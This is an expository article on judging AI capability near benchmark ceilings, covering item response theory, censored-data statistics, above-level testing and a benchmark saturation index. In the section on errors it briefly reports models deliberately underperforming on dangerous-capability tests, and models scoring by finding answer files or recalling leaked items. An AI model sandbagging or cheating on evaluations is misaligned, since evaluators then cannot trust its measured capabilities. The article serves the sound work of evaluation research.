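# Judging AI capabilities above the ceiling of existing tests

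## What a test can and cannot show near its ceiling

AI developers and outside evaluators learn what a model can do mainly by testing it. A test suite, or benchmark, is a collection of items such as exam questions, programming tasks or simulated break-ins to a computer network. An evaluator runs the model on each item, marks each attempt right or wrong, and reports the share it got right. Companies and governments rely on these results when deciding whether a model is safe to release and how closely its developer must guard it.

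Every test has a ceiling, the highest level of ability that its scores can distinguish from higher levels. A school arithmetic test has a low ceiling, so a bright twelve-year-old and a professor of mathematics both get full marks. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling, or to one another, that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate term, stagnation, for when top models tie well below the ceiling. Such a tie may come from a noisy test or from a weakness that all current models share, and a later generation may break it.

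### Ability, difficulty and the chance of success

A raw percentage treats all items alike. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that educational testers built for human exams, instead estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, on one scale. The link between the two is an S-shaped curve. As Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, describes it, the chance of a right answer is close to zero for someone far below the item's level, rises slowly, then quickly, and flattens out as it nears certainty. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply the same logistic curve to language models:

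P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve climbs. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds on it half the time. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits, and when a = 1, each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. This assumes that one number can represent ability, which Livingston concedes is only roughly true for many real tests.

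An item with a predictable outcome is of little use for measurement. Statisticians measure this usefulness as the item's information, which for this curve is a² × P × (1 − P). Information peaks at a²/4, when ability equals difficulty, and falls as the gap between them grows in either direction. The table gives the figures for a = 1, along with the chance that a model solves twenty such items in a row, which is used later.

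| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Chance of success on one item | Information from one item | Chance of solving 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | one in a million |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 70% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 95% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 99% |

An evaluator would need about a hundred items six logits below a model's level to learn as much about that level as from one well-matched item. The most useful items therefore change as models improve. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday sentence completions, the most informative items shifted from very easy ones at the start to very difficult ones at the end. The same suite that measured last year's models well may provide almost no information about this year's.

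### Twenty out of twenty

Suppose a model attempts twenty independent items of the same kind and solves them all. The textbook error bar for an observed proportion p̂ from n trials is based on √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This is zero when p̂ is 1, which would imply certainty that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) call this "clearly not right" in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. A model that sometimes fails can still solve all twenty. If its true success rate is p, it does so with probability p^20, which equals 5% when p = 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.86. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds on at least 86% of items like these. Solving a hundred out of a hundred would raise this lower bound to 97%.

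Bowyer and colleagues find the exact method too cautious and recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. With a perfect score on twenty items, switching moves the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval only from 83% to 84%. The independence of the questions matters far more. If the twenty questions concern four passages of text, and a model gets either all or none of the questions on each passage right, the evaluator has in effect run four trials, and the one-sided bound drops from 86% to 47%.

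On the logistic curve with a = 1, the lower bound of 86% on the success rate corresponds to a lower bound on ability of about 1.8 logits above the items. There is no upper bound. The usual estimate of ability is the value that makes the observed answers most probable. As the last column of the table shows, the probability of a perfect score keeps rising with ability, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. A single miss makes the estimate finite. A score of nineteen out of twenty gives an estimate of 2.9 logits above the items, with a 90% interval from about 1.3 to 6.0. This interval is asymmetric, extending much further above the estimate than below it.

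A finite ability estimate for a perfect score requires adding something to the data. Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, lists eight ways to do this. One treats the perfect score as half a point short of perfect, which in this example puts the model 3.7 logits above the items. Using a quarter of a point gives 4.4, and another method, which adds one invented right answer and one invented wrong answer, gives 3.0. Wright regards most of the difference between the methods as "hair-splitting", because they all assume that the person was given the test because it roughly suited them, and so their ability must be only a little beyond its range. That is a fair guess for a pupil in a class. But evaluators often run an AI model on a suite because it exists and earlier models struggled with it, which is a much weaker reason to think the new model is only slightly too good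 for it.

Even in human testing, the added assumption can largely determine the result. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) reanalysed answers to the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on a scale where 100% means mastery of every task in the domain. The same perfect scores translated to 67%, 75% or 100%, depending on the estimator.

Livingston points out that how uncertain a perfect score is depends on what we use it to estimate. We can be fairly sure that the test-taker would solve more items from the same pool. But the score leaves their ability very uncertain, because "we don't know how high" it is, and only a harder test will help.

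How the evaluator records the result also matters. Suppose five hypothetical models have true abilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the suite's ceiling is 3.5. An accurate record is 1, 2, 3, "at least 3.5", "at least 3.5". The last two values are right-censored, meaning they are known only to be at least as large as some limit, and statisticians have methods for such data, including Tobit regression. If the evaluator leaves the top two models out, the data are truncated. The average then falls from 3 to 2, and a later reader cannot tell that anything is missing. If the evaluator enters 3.5 for both as if it were a measurement, the average is 2.6 and progress seems to stop at the ceiling.

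### Scores that stop short of 100%

A test suite has clearly run out of useful items when a model gets full marks. This can also happen while the best score is still well below 100%, either because the suite has too few hard items or because some of its items are broken. These two cases should be interpreted in opposite ways.

*MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on all 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text. The models averaged above 90% on 49.7% of the items, so nearly half the items did little to separate them. No model solved 695 of the items, but manual checks found that 27.8% of those were defective, with wrong or debatable answers, so only the rest leave room to measure stronger models.

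An audit of physics benchmarks found fewer real failures than the scores suggested. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers that benchmarks had marked wrong. On three benchmarks built from public exercises, only 4 of 152 apparent failures were the model's own. The rest came from bad questions, bad reference answers or bad marking. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same number. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and other condensed matter, the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped one, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some of the other gains deserve more caution. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions, the physics score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but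 the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. For that benchmark and the three public ones, the auditors also looked only at questions on which every attempt had failed, which tends to push scores up because wrong answers marked as correct are never examined.

Faulty items put a test's effective ceiling below 100%, and a rough calculation can estimate where it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no honest solution could pass those tests, the ceiling was near 84%, and the best models had about 3 points left to gain rather than 19.

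When experts can't check every item, the pattern of failures can help identify wrong answer keys. Stronger models do better than weaker ones on a hard item, but they tend to do worse when the answer key is wrong, because their correct answers are marked as errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a curve of success rate against model ability to each item twice, once with success rising to 100% for the strongest models and once with it falling to zero, and flags the item if the second curve fits better. This evidence is weakest for the items an evaluator near the ceiling would want to check, because the best models can also all score zero on an item that is too hard for them.

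### Errors that lower a score and errors that raise it

Broken answer keys usually make a model look weaker than it is, and so does weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort made to get a model to show its full ability, through tools, prompts and computing budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a common type of memory flaw in software when first tested. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The first test correctly showed that the model could exploit at least 5% of these flaws, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude that the model couldn't exploit many more.

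Deliberate underperformance has the same effect. If a model recognises a test for dangerous skills and fails on purpose, its failures don't show that it lacks those skills, though its successes still count as evidence of ability. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. They regard the lower bounds as conclusive, which goes too far, or at least omits the condition that the success must be genuine.

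A model that saw the answers in training, or that finds the answer file during the test, can score twenty out of twenty without the ability that the items are meant to measure. No error-bar formula can correct for this, because the 86% bound holds only if each success would carry over to a new item of the same kind. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark in which models sort scanned documents into categories, found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. A model that classified every page correctly should therefore score about 90%, and a higher score is a warning that some successes may be false. A published result of 98.8% means that the model reproduced most of the wrong labels. About 35% of the test pages also have a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model can often recall a page instead of classifying it.

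A single suite often contains both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject working code, while others have tests loose enough to accept half-finished code. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the passed tasks must include broken ones that make up at least a tenth of the suite. Nobody can tell from the pass rate alone whether it is too high or too low.

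When a model solves every item in a suite, weak elicitation cannot have lowered its score. Leaked answers or cheating may still have raised it, so the score is only as reliable a lower bound on the model's capability as the evaluator's checks for both.

### Capability thresholds

These scores have practical consequences because several companies have policies, and some governments have laws, that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must put stronger safeguards in place. The developer then needs to know whether a model has reached the threshold.

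Suppose a company promises tighter security for any model that succeeds at least half the time at network break-ins that take a human expert forty hours. Evaluators call this kind of measure a time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which they predict a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The company's test suite has twenty break-in exercises, and each takes an expert about eight hours.

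Model A solves all twenty exercises. If it did so without cheating, the company can say that A succeeds on at least 86% of eight-hour exercises. It cannot say whether A is above or below the threshold, because A's success rate on forty-hour break-ins might be 5% or 95%, and the suite's results would be the same in either case. If A also solved two hundred more exercises of the same length, the lower bound would rise from 86% to nearly 99%, but the company still could not say which side of the threshold A is on.

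Model B solves two of the twenty, so its success rate on such exercises is at most about 28%, again with 95% confidence. A model that can manage forty-hour break-ins should manage most eight-hour ones, so B is probably below the threshold. For B, the suite works as a rule-out evaluation, a test chosen so that failing it is good evidence that a model is below the threshold. The inference still depends on good elicitation and on B having tried. Barnett and Thiergart would accept it in principle, but only for misuse by people, and only if the testers are better at drawing out B's abilities than any attacker would be.

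An easy test is therefore a sensible choice as long as models fail it. It costs little to run, and the gap between the test and the threshold serves as a safety margin, which early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies explicitly called for. The size of the margin is a guess about how much harder the dangerous task is than the test. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the gap may be smaller than the company expects, or that models may become able to do both at the same time. Once a model passes, the company can no longer rely on the margin, and the test doesn't show how far the model still is from the threshold.

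## Human tests with a ceiling and the methods for censored data

Psychologists and schools were testing people who got everything right long before anyone tested AI models. In one common kind of memory test, the examiner reads out a list of 9 to 15 words and the person repeats as many as they can. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) cites a survey that found ceiling effects in at least a quarter of such tasks, and in at least half of the tasks that ask people to remember word pairs. The standard statistical method for handling these scores came from economics.

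### Regression with a limit

In the 1950s the economist James Tobin wanted to explain how much households spend on durable goods. Many households had bought none, so a plot of spending against income had a row of points at zero and no straight line fitted it. He published his solution, which economists later named Tobit, in *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables* (*Econometrica*, 1958). According to Amemiya's *Tobit Models* (1982), Tobin applied it to 735 households, using liquid assets and the age of the household head as predictors.

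A ceiling is the same problem turned upside down. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, write the model for a test with a highest possible score c:

y\* = β′x + e, where e is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²

y = y\* if y\* is below c, and y = c otherwise

Here y\* is the latent score, the one a person would get if the test had no ceiling, and y is the score on record. The predictors x might be age or time, and β holds their weights. The analyst looks for the β and σ that make the recorded scores most probable. Each person contributes one term to that probability, and the terms multiply:

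- for a score below the ceiling, (1/σ) × φ((y − β′x)/σ)
- for a score at the ceiling, 1 − Φ((c − β′x)/σ)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The first term is largest when the prediction equals the score, and falls away on both sides. The second is the probability that the latent score is c or more. Take a ceiling of 4 and σ = 1. For someone at the ceiling, a prediction of 3 gives a term of 0.16, a prediction of 4 gives 0.50 and a prediction of 6 gives 0.98. A prediction of 10 does barely better than 6. The capped score therefore counts against any line that passes well below the ceiling, but hardly helps to choose among lines that pass well above it.

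### A trend that runs into the ceiling

Suppose true ability is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in six successive periods, a rise of 1 per period. A test with a ceiling of 4 gives scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. Ordinary regression on those scores gives a slope of 0.63, and progress seems to stop after the fourth period.

Dropping the capped scores leaves 1, 2, 3 and a slope of exactly 1, but this works only because the points lie on a perfect line, and real scores scatter. Suppose a large group takes the test in each period, with latent scores spread around the same trend in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In period 5 the average latent score is 5, and only 16% of the group score below 4. Dropping the capped scores keeps only those people, whose average is about 3.5. The slope is then 0.69, little better than leaving the capped scores in.

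| Treatment of scores at the ceiling | Slope, no scatter | Slope, with scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Take 4 as the true value | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Drop them | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Enter them as "at least 4" (Tobit) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Amemiya describes a quick correction due to the economist William Greene. If the predictors follow a normal distribution, ordinary regression multiplies the true slope by exactly the share of scores that are not at the limit, so dividing by that share recovers it. In the example, 58% of the scores are below the ceiling, so the estimated slope of 0.61 becomes 0.61 / 0.58 = 1.05. This is close to the true slope, even though the predictor, time, is evenly spaced rather than normally distributed. Amemiya advises against relying on the correction without knowing how it behaves when the predictors are not normal.

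Tobit gets the right slope in the table because ability kept rising in a straight line. If the six true values had been 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, the scores would have been the same, and so would the Tobit slope. The capped scores show only that ability was at least 4. Beyond that, the estimate above the ceiling extends the early trend on the assumption that it continued.

### Ceilings in repeated tests

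Wang and colleagues measured how much a ceiling distorts results when researchers test the same people several times. They simulated 200 people on five occasions and repeated the simulation 500 times. The average score rose in a straight line from 7.5 to 12.5, and a person's starting level was unrelated to how much they improved. They then imposed ceilings of 15, 14 and 13 and fitted an ordinary growth model as if the capped scores were the true scores.

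| Ceiling | Share capped on last occasion | Estimated growth (true value 5.00) | Correlation of start and growth (true value 0) | Runs in which the test chose a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.01 | 0.00 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 18% | 4.75 | −0.24 | 34.2% |
| 14 | 29% | 4.52 | −0.41 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 43% | 4.16 | −0.60 | 0% |

The growth estimate is affected least, and is only 17% too low even when 43% of the final scores are capped. The errors in the other two columns would mislead a reader more because they look like real findings. An analyst would report that progress is slowing down and that the people who start ahead improve least, but the ceiling would have caused both results. The false slowdown appears in about two thirds of the runs even when only 18% of the final scores are capped.

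Deleting everyone who ever reached the ceiling left the estimates biased, and made the estimate of the starting level worse, because most of the deleted people were strong performers. Treating capped scores as missing also failed. The Tobit version of the growth model gave 5.00 under all three ceilings, with a standard error that rose only from 0.14 to 0.16. This result is impressive, but the test favored the model because the data came from the same normal distributions that the model assumes.

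Wang and colleagues also applied the Tobit analysis to data from 608 adults, who heard the same list of 12 words four times and recalled as many as they could after each reading. By the fourth trial, 44% of those under 40 recalled all 12 words, against 16% of those aged 60 and over. In an ordinary analysis, the youngest group appeared to learn the least, with an average gain of 3.57 words against 3.87 for the middle-aged and 3.81 for the oldest. The Tobit analysis put the youngest first, with a gain of 4.30 words against 4.25 for the middle-aged and 3.96 for the oldest. In both analyses, even the widest gap between two groups is less than twice its standard error, so neither ranking is reliable. But the correction does remove any reason to think that younger adults learn less. Wang and colleagues advise caution when more than 20% of participants are at the ceiling on any one occasion.

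Ceilings do less harm in some other uses, such as the value-added ratings that American school districts have given teachers. These measure roughly how much better a teacher's pupils score than their earlier results would predict. Koedel and Betts (2010), in *Value Added to What?*, found that a wide range of ceilings hardly changed the ratings, even though pupils who already get full marks cannot show any improvement, which could penalise teachers of strong classes. The ratings changed substantially only when the ceiling was as low as in tests of minimum competency, which most pupils pass easily. Higher ceilings probably have little effect because a teacher's rating averages over a whole class, most of whom usually score below the ceiling. A score at the limit can also be informative. Resch and Isenberg (2014), in *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*,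 found that pupils with the lowest possible score in a large urban district also scored, on average, at or near the bottom in other years.

### When the bell curve is wrong

Tobit assumes that the errors are normal and have the same variance for everyone. In ordinary regression, the slope converges on the right value as the sample grows, even if neither assumption holds. Amemiya's survey shows that Tobit estimates still converge when the errors are correlated over time, but if the errors are not normal or their variance is unequal, the estimates can stay wrong however much data the analyst collects.

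The weakness comes from the term for capped scores. The data give the share of people above the ceiling, and the model uses the bell curve to turn that share into a distance. If the ceiling is one standard deviation above the average and the latent scores are normal, the people at the ceiling are on average 0.53 standard deviations above it. If the scores instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, they are 0.71 above it. With the ceiling at two standard deviations, the figures are 0.37 and 0.71, so the higher the ceiling, the more the answer depends on the shape of a tail nobody has observed. Amemiya reports calculations by the economist Arthur Goldberger in which the Laplace distribution caused especially large errors.

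Unequal variance can be worse. In one calculation in Amemiya's survey, the true average was −1 and only values above zero were recorded. Half the values had a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 0.5. With unlimited data, an analyst who assumed equal variance would estimate the average as −121. This is an extreme case, since only about 9% of the values were above zero and the analyst did not know how many others there were. *Robustness of the Tobit Estimators to Heteroskedasticity and Non-Normality* (Arabmazar, 1981) showed that unequal variance also biases the usual form of Tobit, in which the analyst knows how many values are at the limit.

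Medical statisticians and engineers worked on the same problem largely independently of the economists. A patient who is alive when a trial ends has survived for at least the length of the trial, and a machine that is still running will last at least as long as it already has. These fields' methods, known as survival analysis, relax Tobit's assumptions to different degrees. The mildest change replaces the bell curve with another distribution, such as the Weibull, which engineers use for times to failure. Wang and colleagues point out that this requires changing only the two functions in the likelihood. The change helps if the analyst has reason to prefer the new distribution.

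The Kaplan–Meier curve, used in medical trials, assumes no particular shape for the distribution. It estimates the share of patients who survive beyond each date, and counts each patient as at risk only up to the day they were last seen. For test scores, the score takes the place of time. In the example above, the curve would show that 42% of all the scores are 4 or more, and would end there. It could be extended only if some of the people had also taken a test with a higher ceiling.

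Another method uses medians. If fewer than half of a group are at the ceiling, the group's median is the same as it would be without the ceiling. The econometrician James Powell built a regression method on this fact, and Amemiya recommends this method when an analyst suspects unequal variance. In the example, the medians of the six groups are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4, and a line with slope 1, cut off at 4, fits them perfectly. The analyst has to assume that the line is straight but doesn't have to assume a bell curve.

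### Giving the harder test early

Schools can also give pupils a test made for older ones, a practice known as above-level testing. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. It drew on talent searches in which seventh and eighth graders who had scored in the top few per cent on their schools' standardised tests sat the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The children had scored within a few percentage points of each other on the school tests, but according to Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), their SAT scores spread out much like those of high school seniors.

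The scores were spread widely enough to identify very rare ability. Newswise's *SAT accurate predictor of future creativity and success for bright kids* puts the average for high school juniors and seniors at about 500 on each part. Twelve-year-olds who scored above 700 in mathematics or 630 on the verbal part were in the top one in 10,000 for their age.

The researchers followed the children into adulthood to check whether the wider spread of scores was more than noise. Medical Xpress' *Researchers confirm link between high test scores in adolescence and adult accomplishments* (2016) describes a replication with a second group at about the same level. By the age of 40, 37% of this group had doctorates, 7.5% had tenure as professors and 9% held at least one patent. They had achieved more than people who had been in the top 1% as adolescents, although the two groups would get nearly the same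 scores on an ordinary school test. The SAT ranking clearly carried information that the school tests had lost. This does not prove that the SAT measured a fixed talent, since a child with a remarkable score may also get better courses and more attention.

The gain depended on timing. Matthew Makel of Duke University's talent programme says in Duke Today (2016) that an easier test would not have set these students apart from many of their peers, and neither would the same test taken a year or two later. By then, too many of their peers would have caught up with what the SAT can measure.

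*Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (Vanderbilt University, 2007) reports that the careers of 2,409 adults who had been in the top 1% at age 13 differed according to their pattern of abilities. A single score, even from a hard enough test, would not have distinguished between people with very different strengths.

### Scoring a perfect paper

The ability that best fits a perfect paper is infinite, but a testing agency still has to report a finite score. Bayesian scoring starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how ability varies in the population. It multiplies the prior by the probability of the answers at each ability level, and the score is the peak or average of the resulting distribution.

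The table uses the earlier example of twenty right answers out of twenty, on items of equal difficulty with a = 1. It shows the peak for four normal priors, in logits above the items.

| Average of the population | Standard deviation | Estimated ability after 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same level as the items) | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.2 |

The answers are identical in all four rows. They are evidence against low abilities, but only the prior makes very high ones unlikely. Relying on the prior this way is reasonable for a school exam, because the agency knows from the results of many thousands of earlier candidates how rare very high ability is.

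Weighted-likelihood scoring does not need a population. In the simple model used here, it multiplies the probability of the answers by the square root of the test's information. Information shrinks as ability moves away from the difficulty of the items, so the weight pulls the estimate towards the range the test covers. With n equally difficult items and r right answers, the estimated ability is the natural logarithm of (r + ½)/(n − r + ½). For twenty out of twenty this is ln 41, or 3.7 logits, almost the same as counting the paper as half a point short of perfect.

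For a hundred right answers out of a hundred, the formula gives 5.3 logits, 1.6 more than for twenty out of twenty. The extra eighty answers do rule out more of the lower abilities, but the person has solved nothing harder, so the gain comes from the length of the test. The method corrects a known bias in the usual estimate. It can't show how far above the test somebody is, and a score of this kind should not be used in comparisons as if it were a measurement. The same applies to a finite estimate that rests on assumed failures on harder tasks, such as one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

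### What AI evaluators can borrow

Recording a capped score as "at least" that score works for AI tests without any change. It requires no assumptions about the models, and it prevents the false slowdown that appeared in the simulations. Tobit and related methods can also help with questions about many models, such as how fast scores rose over three years, provided that most of the models are below the ceiling. They help less with the question evaluators of frontier models usually ask, which is about the one or two newest models, because those are the ones at the ceiling.

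An examiner can use population data to estimate the ability of a twelve-year-old who reaches a test's ceiling, because testers have measured that population for decades and it changes slowly. AI models are few, they come from a handful of companies that use similar methods, and each generation is meant to surpass the last. An evaluator could still build a prior from last year's models. If their average ability matched the difficulty of the items, with a standard deviation of 1 logit, a perfect score would put the new model at 2.1 logits. If the new generation had moved up by 3 logits, the right prior would have given 3.6. The evaluator ran the test to find out whether there had been such a jump, but using last year's models as the prior means assuming that there was none.

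Even the position of the ceiling may be uncertain. Tobit assumes that the ceiling is known, which Wang and colleagues consider an easy assumption to meet, as it is for a list of 12 words. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests had put the ceiling near 84%, but this was not known until an audit. An analyst who set the ceiling at 100% would have treated a score of 81% as an exact measurement well below the ceiling.

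Above-level testing is the remedy most worth copying, but also the hardest. Stanley could use the SAT because colleges already needed it for seventeen-year-olds. It came with answer keys, and the scores of older students showed what a 700 meant. Nobody has a stock of exams written for more capable AI models, so evaluators have to write the harder tasks themselves, often at the limit of what human experts can solve and mark. They also have less time to use them. Makel's window for the SAT was a year or two, while the best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. The evidence that a very high SAT score at twelve meant something came from following people to the age of 40, but a developer has to decide what a model's score means before releasing the model.

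## Sixty AI benchmarks and how to tell that one is saturated

Researchers had no agreed way to decide whether an AI benchmark had reached its ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues proposed a calculation that anyone can repeat from a public table of scores and applied it to 60 benchmarks.

The researchers started from 61 reports that large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba released between January 2022 and November 2025, which together used 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and up-to-date results for several models. They then added tests to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. The final 60 benchmarks ranged in age from one month to more than nine years. Most are popular, so the findings may not apply to little-used tests. By the researchers' measure, 29 of the 60 show high or very high saturation.

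### From five scores to an index

The calculation needs the number of items, n, and the five best scores, written as shares between 0 and 1. The first step estimates the standard error of a score s, which is roughly how far chance might have moved it:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / √n)

The textbook formula has n where this one has √n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the smaller number because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would seem to separate almost any two models. The remaining steps combine the errors of the first and fifth scores, divide the gap between those scores by the combined error, and turn the result into an index:

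SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

R is the normalised score range. If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and the index S is 1. As the gap between them grows relative to the error, S falls towards 0. An index below 0.01 counts as very low saturation, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, and 0.9 or above as very high.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The standard error of that difference, SE_Δ, is √((0.0079 + 0.0177) / √500), or 0.034. Dividing the gap of 0.010 by this error gives R = 0.30, so the saturation index, exp(−R²), is about 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, the first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart. The error is 9.3 points, so R is 1.23 and the index is 0.22.

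| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | R | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.99 | very high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.30 | 0.92 | very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.51 | 0.77 | high |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.78 | 0.55 | moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 1.23 | 0.22 | low |

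The index depends heavily on the square root of n. Using the full n instead lowers the index for MATH-500 from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same bin, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). Using the full n lowers every index, so the count of 29 could only fall. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting the saturated ones.

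R also differs from an ordinary significance test. The usual 95% standard requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is smaller than that under this formula, but it is nearly nine standard errors when calculated with the full n.

### A high index on an unsolved test

LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has the highest index in the table, yet its best models score only about 79%. The index is high whenever the gap between the models is small compared with the expected error, even if the scores are far from 100%. The expected error is larger for scores further from 100%. It is about 10 points on LiveBench and 3 on MATH-500, although LiveBench has twice as many items, so the same gap produces a higher index on LiveBench. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as a tie near the ceiling, but they use the best score so far as their estimate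 of the ceiling. The best models are therefore always near it, and the index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. They acknowledge this and describe LiveBench as a probable case of stagnation.

A high index thus means that the benchmark cannot separate these five models, but they may not have solved the task. On MATH-500, the scores themselves suggest that the models can solve nearly all of the test's problems, which is real progress on such problems if the test is valid.

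### What delays saturation

Several common precautions made no measurable difference to saturation. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The better-balanced comparison between 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers and 28 with fixed choices also showed no meaningful difference. The 16 multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than the 44 in English only, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old compared with 49. Popularity, measured by citations, no longer made a difference once the researchers accounted for age.

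Age had a modest effect. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five. That difference isn't statistically significant on its own, though age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the factors together.

The other was size. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, though part of this result comes from the formula for the index. If a test with 100 items has an index of 0.9, a test with 10,000 items and the same top scores has an index of 0.35. More items help separate models that are close together, but they don't raise the ceiling if they are no harder than the old ones, as with the two hundred extra eight-hour break-ins described earlier.

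Questions written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but it has since become saturated. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 97.5% to 98.5% for five models on the first version, and 89.2% to 95.0% for the same models on the harder second version.

### Tasks with no single right answer

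A tie at 79% could also be permanent. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a reliability ceiling that no model can exceed, however large. It is the share of the uncertainty about the right answer that the prompt removes:

reliability ceiling = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the answer Y before anyone reads the prompt X, and I(X; Y) is the part that reading the prompt removes. Suppose that eight answers are equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and that the prompt narrows them to two equally good ones. The prompt has removed 2 of the 3 bits, so the reliability ceiling is two thirds. If the answer key contains only one of the two, chosen at random, even a perfect model will score 50%. A ceiling below 1 therefore limits the score a model can expect, but the ceiling is not itself that score.

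Majumdar divides the shortfall into two parts. Extra information, such as a missing document or the user's preferences, can close the first. The second remains because people legitimately disagree about what a good answer is. Creative writing always has the second part, while a fully specified program has neither.

Majumdar looked for such ceilings by applying the saturation index to benchmarks grouped by task. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one of them showed high saturation. Question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions, such as Natural Questions, showed the same pattern as the writing benchmarks.

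This refinement is useful because it makes the meaning of a tie depend on the task. In mathematics, where a sound question has one answer, a tie at 80% points to a weakness in the models or faults in the test. In creative writing, 80% may be the highest score possible. The evidence is only suggestive because the comparison infers the ceilings from scores. Poor reference answers or a shared weakness could produce the same pattern. Majumdar also proves that when an ambiguous task is marked against one randomly chosen reference answer, two runs of the test will not agree perfectly on the models' scores. A leaderboard that averages writing and mathematics mixes these unstable scores with stable ones.

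### The noise ceiling of SWE-bench Verified

Faulty items also create a noise ceiling, the highest score that a perfect and honest test-taker could get. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, including wrong answers and leaked items, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. The best-studied case is SWE-bench Verified, which has a noise ceiling of about 84%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the faults arose and why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February.

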